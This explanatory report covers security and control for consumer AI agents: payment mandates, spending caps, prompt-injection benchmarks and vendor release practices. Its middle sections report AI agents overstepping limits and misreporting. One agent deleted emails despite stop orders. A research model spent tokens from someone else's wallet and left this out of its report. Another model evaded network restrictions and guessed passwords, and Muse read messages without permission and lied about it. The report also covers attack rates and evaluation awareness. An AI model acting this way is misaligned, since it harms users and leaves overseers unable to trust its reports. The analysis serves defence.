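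Who bears the loss also matters. An agent that deletes its user's holiday photos harms the person who chose to use it, while one that forwards a friend's medical news harms someone who never agreed to the risk. The cost of a wrong purchase could fall on the user, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's developer, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists who bears it among the questions that current payment systems cannot resolve.

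| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears a mistake | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | Yes, nobody else has seen it | Nobody | None needed |
| Send a message | Only during a delay before it leaves | The user and anyone the message exposes | A delay for routine replies, approval for new recipients or private data |
| Archive an email | Yes | The user, who loses a little time | A log with an undo button |
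| Delete an email or file | Yes, while a copy exists | Usually the user | Deletion to the bin only, with a limit per task |
| Buy something | Often, through a return or a disputed charge | The user, the shop or the card issuer | A spending cap, a list of payees, and approval or a signed mandate |
| Change a password | Only if the user can still get in | The user, who may lose the account | The user does it |

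An action can do more harm when an agent repeats it many times. Archiving one email is harmless, but if an agent archives 5,000, the user may have to work out which ones belonged in the inbox. A limit on the number of changes per task prevents this and needs only a counter.

### Spending caps and single-use card numbers

A cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending. If an agent is allowed to make 12 payments of up to $250 each, a hijacked agent can spend $3,000. Adding a $1,000 limit on the total reduces the worst case to that amount, but a program then has to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would push it over the limit.

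How well a spending cap protects the user depends on where it is enforced. A cap in the vendor's code, unlike one in the model's prompt, holds even if an attacker controls the model, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the card number. The card issuer can enforce a cap in both cases because it has to authorise the charge. A prepaid card with $100 on it is a crude version of the same control.

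Some issuers also offer single-use card numbers, which work for one purchase, often up to a set amount, and charge the user's normal account. If the agent or the shop leaks the number after the purchase, no one can use it again. The shop needs no new software, so this would suit an agent like Instinct, which pays with the user's bank card. But anyone who gets the number before the purchase can use it, and the issuer doesn't check whether the agent bought the right thing.

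Neither control stops a small purchase that the user didn't want. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a journalist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen and had them delivered for $31.43, which a $50 cap would have allowed. Finding eggs doesn't require a payment card, so the simplest remedy would have been to withhold the card from the agent until the user approved a purchase.

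### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed its standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2 is based on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Its designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every model as a possible attacker, including the user's own shopping agent.

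Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present signs for the exact basket and price. To have the agent buy something in their absence, the user signs an "open" mandate with conditions, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular basket. *Agents of Commerce* uses the names from an earlier version, "intent mandate" for the conditions and "cart mandate" for the basket.

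The documentation includes an example in which an agent may buy one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200, within an hour. The purchase runs like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable item and shop, and the payment mandate contains the price limit and the payee.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no model involved, shows both to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them.
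3. The agent finds the trainers for $199. The shop signs a description of the basket, and the agent signs closed mandates tied to that description.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures, the amount and the payee. If everything matches, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that the item and shop are on the user's list. It then asks its payment processor to take the money, and the processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.

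The shop and the credential provider check different things. The credential provider refuses to release a token if the price has risen to $210, and the shop refuses the order if the agent has put two pairs in the basket. Either way, the agent gets a signed receipt with an error code, and the attempt ends. If a verifier can't tell whether the purchase meets a condition, it must also refuse, but it can use a different error code to bring the user back to approve the actual basket.

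Companies other than the agent's vendor enforce these checks deterministically. A malicious product listing can still lead the agent to choose worse trainers if the user's list allows several, but it can't cause a payment above $200 or to another payee.

However, the agent drafts the mandate, so a hijacked agent can draft one that is too broad, and the user might sign it. The participants in Yan's experiment approved many things they hadn't asked for, and a screen full of payment conditions may not make people more careful. A longer mandate also gives an attacker more time to exploit it, and someone waiting for a sale might need one that lasts for weeks.

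Repeated use of a mandate is another weak point. Under AP2, an agent must not sign for a second basket under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. But this rule applies to the agent's own software, and AP2 permits payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. If none of these companies tracks how a mandate is used, a hijacked agent might turn one $200 mandate into several $199 charges.

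Payment limits are easy to get wrong. AP2 defines the price range in cents, but the example in its documentation has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read that number as cents would cap the purchase at about one dollar. Reading a limit in cents as dollars would instead multiply it by 100.

When a purchase is disputed, AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the user approved and what the shop sold. Others still have to decide who pays, but this evidence may be better than having only a chat with the agent as a record of what the user wanted.

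AP2 also works only if the seller supports it. A plumber who emails a PDF and asks for a bank transfer has no signed basket, so paying the invoice from earlier sections would need a different control, such as a list of saved payees at the user's bank.

### The card networks' schemes

PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026) describes Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One as racing to provide the payment infrastructure for agents. Visa and Mastercard rely on payment tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026). A token stands in for the card number, and the card network can restrict where it works. This gives the network some control over each purchase, whichever company's agent the customer uses.

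In June 2026, OpenAI and Visa announced a deal meant to help developers and shops accept Visa payments that agents initiate, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hale's *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* (2026) describes the integration as still to come, so dots may not pay this way yet.

It is less clear whether Muse uses Mastercard's scheme. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), an article about Mastercard's new Pay for Machines tool, quotes the company's head of product calling the sudden emergence of agents like Muse a "turning point" for this kind of shopping. That comment is about demand and doesn't show that Muse uses the scheme.

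*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers are wary of letting an agent make the final decision. A token alone doesn't leave that decision to the shopper, so the agent or the wallet still has to show them the purchase first, as AP2 does when the user is present.

### Drafts, delays and spare copies

The safest way to let an agent handle messages is to have it write drafts and leave the sending to the user, who then sees the full text and the recipient in a familiar app. However, Gmail has no permission scope that lets an ordinary app create drafts without also letting it send them, so the agent vendor's own code has to block sending.

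For routine replies, a program can hold each message before sending it, but the delay helps only if the user looks in time. If someone checks their phone every two hours, a 30-second delay, the longest that Gmail's "Undo Send" offers, would give them a chance to catch a wrong message about 0.4 percent of the time. A 30-minute delay would raise that to 25 percent, and a two-hour delay would cover every message. Few people want all their replies to arrive two hours late, so it makes sense to use long delays for new recipients and short ones for people the user writes to often.

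No setting can take back private information once an agent has sent it, such as the home address that Muse gave to Matt Robb's buyer. An agent should therefore treat such disclosures as irreversible, even on services with an "unsend" button.

Deletions are easier to make safe than payments or messages, because the user's own software can keep a copy. Gmail normally holds deleted mail in the bin for 30 days, and an agent limited to the gmail.modify scope can't empty it early. Files need more care, because an agent that runs commands on a computer can usually delete them without putting them in the bin.

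Snapshots cover that case by preserving a folder or disk as it was at a particular moment, often storing only what changes afterwards. If the agent ruins a folder of receipts at noon, the user can restore the version from 11 o'clock. The agent must not have permission to delete the snapshots, or one bad command could remove both the files and the copies. Restoring also discards whatever the user did in the folder after 11, unless they save it separately first. A snapshot restores only data, so it can't undo an email that sent a receipt to the wrong person.

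### Summer Yue's inbox

The safety researcher in Yan's example, whose agent ignored "confirm before acting", was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it because it worked well. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox.

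Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting emails without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion.

The likely cause was context compaction, in which the program condenses earlier text when a long session fills the space available for the model's input. Yue said that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she suspected her real inbox was too large, which would explain why the problem did not appear with the test inbox. As a precaution, she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions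 she could find.

A rule in the program that runs the tool calls, holding every delete call until Yue approved it, would have prevented the deletions. Compaction could not have removed this rule, because it would never have been in the model's context. Restricting the agent to moving emails to the bin would not have stopped it, but Yue could have recovered the emails. A cap of, say, 20 deletions per task would have limited the damage.

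Yue also needed a way to stop the agent without relying on the model. A "stop" sent as a chat message is more text for the model to interpret. A stop button on her phone could have made the surrounding program stop running tool calls. If OpenClaw was using an OAuth token, she could also have used another device to revoke its access to the mailbox.

The agent apologised afterwards and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise has no effect on a later session unless the program saves it and shows it to the model again. Even then, compaction could remove it, as it removed the original instruction.

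### The test wallet

On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get the app's code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Each transaction on Sepolia requires a small fee in test tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens.

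The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, sets of words that work like passwords. It found a wallet with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees. According to the logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the omitted spending only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs.

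The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the model used its own estimate of the harm in place of the owner's permission, and that reasoning would be dangerous with real money.

A cap on the user's card would not have helped, because the model spent from somebody else's wallet. AP2 lets a user restrict an agent to particular payment methods, but the restriction works only if the party taking the payment checks the mandate. An ordinary Ethereum wallet has no such check, and anyone with the recovery phrase can spend from it.

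OpenAI has since added protections to keep models off the internet during similar tests, and its expanded monitoring alerts security staff if one goes online without permission. Blocking the internet would have prevented the spending, but it would also have made the task impossible because Sepolia is online. Consumer agents likewise need internet access for most shopping tasks. A narrower control would let the agent reach Sepolia only through a small program that forwards transactions only from wallets the user has supplied. With no wallet supplied, the program would have blocked every transaction, and the agent would have had to ask for a wallet to finish the task.

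The same program could have listed each payment for the user, so that the record of spending did not depend on the model's report. OpenAI took three months to find the missing entry. By then, Gmail would have permanently erased a deleted message, and many shops would have refused a return.

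## How often agents are hijacked or overstep in tests

Incidents such as the test wallet and Summer Yue's inbox show that agents go wrong, but not how often. To measure the rate, researchers run agents through the same tasks many times in a simulated environment, where they can plant attacks without anyone losing money or email.

### How AgentDojo works

Many of the results for Progent, FIDES and PRUDENTIA come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments: an office with mail, a calendar and cloud files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains invented data and tools for reading and changing it.

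A security test pairs a user task with an injection task. In the banking environment, the user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt", while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks across four environments, then paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 cases. The software puts the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have written it and where the agent will look during the task, such as the body of an email.

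When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the environment. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether it sent money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

The benchmark produces three scores:

- benign utility: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks;
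- utility under attack: the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task with no side effects from the attack;
- targeted attack success rate: the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that pays the bill and then empties the account fails on both of the last two measures. The attack success rate means little without the utility scores, because an agent that does nothing would score zero, the best possible result.

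An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after following the injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can run the attacker's goals as ordinary requests, which shows whether an agent is able to carry them out.

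AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in an email would lose points.

### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack is a message telling the agent that it must do something else before the user's task. A filter that recognises this message would score well but might miss a reworded version. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any one attack, and they designed the benchmark to let others add attacks tuned to a particular defence. When Ma and colleagues tuned attacks to a defence called Progent, more got through than in the original test.

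AgentDojo can count a test case as broken if any of several attacks works on it. If three wordings of an attack each succeed in a different 5 percent of cases, an attacker who can try all three succeeds in 15 percent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July, makes the same criticism of fixed attacks. Anthropic had dropped one older benchmark because its models already scored at or near the maximum. For coding and computer use, it now relies on Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade's attacking agents combine search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve their attacks, and get 200 attempts at each scenario.

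Unlike most real attackers, this one can practise on the test scenarios themselves and fail 199 times without being noticed. In the coding test, though, it has a handicap, because Gray Swan's tool developed its attacks against earlier models and Anthropic then reused them on the new ones. A new model's rate may be low partly because nobody had yet tuned an attack to it.

### Anthropic's published rates

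Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning switched on. "Probes" look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and auto mode adds the reviewer model that checks outgoing actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
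|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (probes) | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| | | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Computer use (probes) | 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| | | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Browser (auto mode) | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| | | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |

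The browser test, run inside Claude Cowork, is the closest to a consumer agent. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack systems to test them, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the attack. About 406 of 1,290 attempts (129 scenarios with ten attempts each) succeeded against Opus 4.8 on its own, and one succeeded with auto mode on. The older model with two extra checks was thus much safer than the newer model alone, which supports the argument that security should not rest on the model.

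Opus 5 had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the red-teamers wrote their attacks with auto mode running. If they didn't, an attacker who practised against auto mode might do better. Anthropic gives no browser result for probes alone, the protection Cowork users have if they leave auto mode off.

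How well a model resists attacks in one setting does not reliably predict how well it resists them in another. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 29.7 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. In computer use, Mythos 5 was the more resistant model, with attacks succeeding 0.82 percent of the time, compared with 2.25 percent for Sonnet 5.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it worked through a graphical interface. A product that uses a cheap helper model to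 read web pages may be only as resistant to prompt injection as that model.

### Comparing vendors

The Opus 5 card also includes a test of several vendors' models, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, and the attacker's goals include stealing private data and making unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, all supplied by people competing to break frontier models.

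| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt against Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, which is more often than 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. The gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models, but Anthropic ran and published the comparison itself. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have had some. This difference may have made its rivals' models look more resistant to attack. Anthropic marks its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable because that model was one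 of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks.

These figures are rates for a model, not for Muse or dots. The products add Sentinel, Custom Rules, approval prompts and other checks, which could lower the rate a great deal.

OpenAI has published figures of its own for an agent, but an old one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, with none of the product's other defences:

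- 99.5 percent of irrelevant instructions and data theft attempts on synthetic web pages, using a text browser;
- 95 percent of irrelevant instructions in the visual browser;
- 78 percent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation;
- 67 percent of attempts in which the agent would first have to go and fetch the data.

The last figure means that a third of the attacks worked. That rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 3.70 percent. The two companies used different attacks a year apart, and OpenAI's may have been unusually hard because it based its visual-browser tests on scenarios identified during red-teaming. OpenAI's figures can be compared with each other. On both kinds of data theft, ChatGPT agent did slightly worse than its predecessor, Operator, running on the o3 model, which resisted 80 and 75 percent of attacks.

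Meta trained its Muse Wonder models not to share private information without permission, according to Pogorelec, and promised in October that a full report with further safety evaluations would follow soon.

A test's design can affect the measured attack rate more than the model does. For example, undefended agents had high attack rates in the SPIDES test mostly because the test simulates the hijacking, so those rates don't show how often real attacks hijack a model.

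### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1 percent and n is 100, the formula gives the 63 percent in the malicious email example. Opus 5's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is 0.2 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 86 percent chance in 1,000. The chance would reach 50 percent after about 350 attempts.

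Published figures suggest that repeated attempts are rarely independent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an attack success rate of 3.1 percent per attempt would grow to 38 percent after 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure is 20 percent. In Anthropic's computer-use test, a rate of 0.54 percent over 200 independent attempts would break about 66 percent of scenarios, or nine of the 14, but only one broke.

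About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 percent), all in the same scenario, where attacks worked about 7.5 percent of the time. The 2,600 attempts at the other 13 scenarios all failed. The 0.54 percent average is therefore far too optimistic for a user whose setup resembles the weak scenario. If ten attempts each had a 7.5 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 54 percent of the time.

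An older result shows the same flattening at much higher rates. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards in February 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99 percent within 24 tries. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

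The formula can also understate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p, and one who has already found a working text elsewhere may need only a single email. But a vendor that notices repeated attempts and blocks the sender reduces n.

For malicious text on a public web page, the expected number of hijacked agents is a more useful measure than the chance that at least one is hijacked. If 100,000 agents read the page and the average success rate is 0.2 percent, the expected number is 200, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the agents all read the same text and may run the same model, so the actual number could be close to zero or in the thousands. Anthropic's browser results are very good by the standards of early 2026. The Decoder called them a big deal, given that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might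 never be fully solved. Even so, a success rate low enough to reassure one user can still mean successful attacks every day for a vendor with millions of users.

### Choosing more access than a task needs

Attack success rates don't measure overreach, which involves no attacker. One easily tested form is choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. For example, an agent asked about today's appointments could use a tool that reads the calendar or one that searches the user's whole workspace, including mail and files.

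The figure that Parkinson and colleagues cited comes from 544 scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offers three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that all six could do the job, so an agent could not plausibly need a higher-privilege one. The test also makes lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. It runs for up to five turns and counts a case as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

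Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Two small open models had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9 percent and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10 percent.

The planted errors explain a lot of this. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. Trying a stronger tool after two connection errors isn't absurd, but on a real account that tool might give access to bank statements. Connectors fail often, so an agent that widens its access after every outage would gradually use most of the rights it holds.

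Models most often used administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least often extended an action to more people or systems. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, used administrator rights in 42.4 percent of cases, skipped a safety check in 45.7 percent and extended an action in 13.1 percent. The scenarios came from fields such as databases, health care and business software, so the rates may not apply to a personal mailbox.

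Telling the model in its prompt to use the least privilege helped only a little once errors piled up. Yang and colleagues improved results substantially with extra training. Labeling the tools may be an easier remedy. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 scenarios with each tool's privilege level visible. Premature use of stronger tools fell for every model that did it at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. This modestly supports the idea behind elastic least privilege, that an agent will use fewer rights if it is shown the drawbacks of using them.

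### Overstepping in use

Vendors also measure whether agents ask before they act. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. The rate was 100 percent for financial transactions and 99.9 percent for high-stakes messages. Almost a year later, Michael and Roesner watched the same product open Gmail and take other actions in its browser without asking. OpenAI's test cases evidently didn't cover everything a user might want to be asked about.

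Anthropic monitored work by its own staff and found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety checks or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. In one case, Opus 5 opened a web page using a command its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. In another, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried common passwords to get back in. An agent may produce 100 responses during a long task, so a rate of 0.01 percent per response could affect nearly 1 percent of such tasks. The rate also excludes any attempts that the monitoring did not detect.

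Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that, in simulated scenarios, the model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* retells Inc. writer Jason Aten's account of a September 2026 incident on Aten's phone. Aten was chatting with a podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to prepare the research. The notification also mentioned a message from Aten's editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this and remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to the messages. "I never gave it permission to read my messages", Aten said. According to TechRadar, Muse then lied about what it had done.

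This is one person's account, and people misremember what they tapped during setup. A log of Muse's tool calls would show which permission it had used. If Aten's memory is right, the failure is more serious than a poor choice of tool. A model can only request the messages, so a setting that denied access must have failed to block the call. The test by Yang and colleagues could not detect this failure because the agent is allowed to use every tool in it.

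### What the tests leave out

Test accounts are smaller and neater than real ones, which is probably why Summer Yue saw no sign of trouble in her test inbox. AgentDojo's longest tasks take 18 tool calls, and the over-privileged tool test stops after five turns. An agent with long-term memory could act on a planted instruction months after reading it, but a test that ends with the task would count the attack as failed.

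The models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity during its behavioural audit, a set of simulated scenarios used to look for misconduct. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judging model found that in 43 percent of transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit is separate from the prompt injection tests, but it is directly relevant to the finding that Opus 5.5 rarely oversteps.

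Nearly all of this work leaves out ordinary users. AgentDojo's requests are clear, and its users never approve anything. Robb's trouble with Muse began when he understood a permission differently from how the software applied it, and a benchmark can't reproduce that kind of misunderstanding without a real user. Yan's experiment included people, but only for 11 minutes and with nothing at stake.

Incident reports come from real accounts, but nobody outside the companies knows how often such incidents happen. Problems like Aten's and Robb's could occur in one task in a thousand or one in ten million. Meta and OpenAI have the logs that could narrow that range. A published count of confirmed hijacks and unauthorised actions per million tasks would be more useful to a prospective user than another test in a simulated bank.

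## Why vendors release agents before their security boundaries are ready

### The release record

In April 2026 Meta postponed the release of Muse to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, later told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had let Muse "hit the minimum bar we needed to". Meta set that bar itself, and Shah conceded that nobody could rule out mistakes.

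In the summer of 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a laboratory test of its hacking skills and broke into a real target. On 7 August the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question how Meta contains and monitors its models. Her letter was about this test, not Meta's consumer agent, which launched a month later.

Muse came out on 8 September, while employees testing it were still posting about security failures. Paul, who saw the posts, describes one about an agent that was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, but got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. NDTV's *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, also mentions uploads of sensitive information without permission. Other posts described reliability problems,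 such as Meta's chief technology officer repeatedly getting logged out and an agent that stopped watching for scarce tickets after about 15 minutes. One employee was very pleased with Muse's travel planning.

Meta began its urgent work on Muse's virtual machines only on 27 August, 12 days before Muse launched. According to an internal post from 18 September, quoted by Koebler, the push lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work may have continued after the public had access.

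On 25 September The Information reported a flaw separate from the one Patrick Wardle had found in the Mac app. According to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), an attacker could have used it to access a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels and a rating it typically uses for incidents with significant impact.

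Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3. The Chinese financial news item *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (格隆汇, 2026) reports, citing a Meta spokesperson, that the attack works only if the user presses "Allow" in a security prompt. Meta said it would add a more prominent warning when Muse recognises that the user is about to connect to a malicious site.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale, supports rating such a flaw lower. It gives a typical worst-case remote flaw 9.8 out of 10 if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and 8.8 if the victim has to click on something. But for agents, requiring a click is not very reassuring. In Anthropic's coding study, testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time. If Muse's users behaved like that, the prompt would stop about one attack in seven. The lower rating could still be right if Meta's prompt made the danger unusually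 clear.

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. By 18 November the total had passed 10 million, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Not everyone who downloads an agent connects a mailbox to it, so fewer people were exposed than these figures suggest.

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. Less than 24 hours earlier, it had held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Such persistence is especially risky in an agent that holds a user's logins. Dots run on the older GPT-6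 Astra, according to an appendix OpenAI (2026) added to that model's safety report on launch day.

In November Reuters saw more posts by Meta employees. One man got regular updates from Muse about fishing weather and tides, and one update ended with the balances of a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were another customer's. Other employees received messages about childcare they had not requested and products they had not ordered. Meta called these isolated incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

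### What the evidence establishes

The dates and the employees' posts are solid evidence that Meta released Muse with known problems, but much weaker evidence of why it did so. Koebler's anonymous source at Meta felt that managers wanted fixes that would not delay the launch, and described "half-baked protections being rushed out". The source was close to the events but is one person, and Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not unusual. Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that he believes leading technology companies rushed these products to market without enough security, but he is inferring this from outside those companies.

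| Question | What documents or named people establish | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Was Muse ready? | Employees reported failures in launch week, and Shah said it had met Meta's minimum bar | That competition led Meta to accept a low bar |
| Did the launch date limit the repairs? | Urgent work began 12 days before launch | That Meta chose weaker fixes to keep the date |
| Why did the severity rating fall? | Meta said the attack needs the user's approval | That Meta wanted the flaw to look smaller |
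| Was dots a response to Muse? | It came three weeks later, at OpenAI's developer conference | That OpenAI would otherwise have waited |
| Does Muse mix up accounts? | Employees received balances and requests they did not recognise | That the data belonged to other users |

The last row could have a harmless explanation. Reuters also reports that Muse made up information about purchases, and a language model can make up a bank balance too. Meta could settle this by checking whether any tool call fetched the two figures in that row.

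The timing of dots is weak evidence too, because OpenAI presumably chose the date of its conference well in advance. Anthropic made a clearer statement about competition when it withdrew, in February 2026, its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the start of Anthropic's reasoning about what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures. Anthropic worried that less careful developers would carry on. However, that decision concerned training frontier models, not giving an agent access to someone's mailbox.

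### Why security loses to speed

No document shows a vendor deciding to release an insecure agent because a rival was ahead. The argument that competition contributes to early releases therefore relies largely on economic reasoning, much of which predates language models.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses when they fail. In his example of disputed cash machine withdrawals, American banks had to show that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, and the British banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

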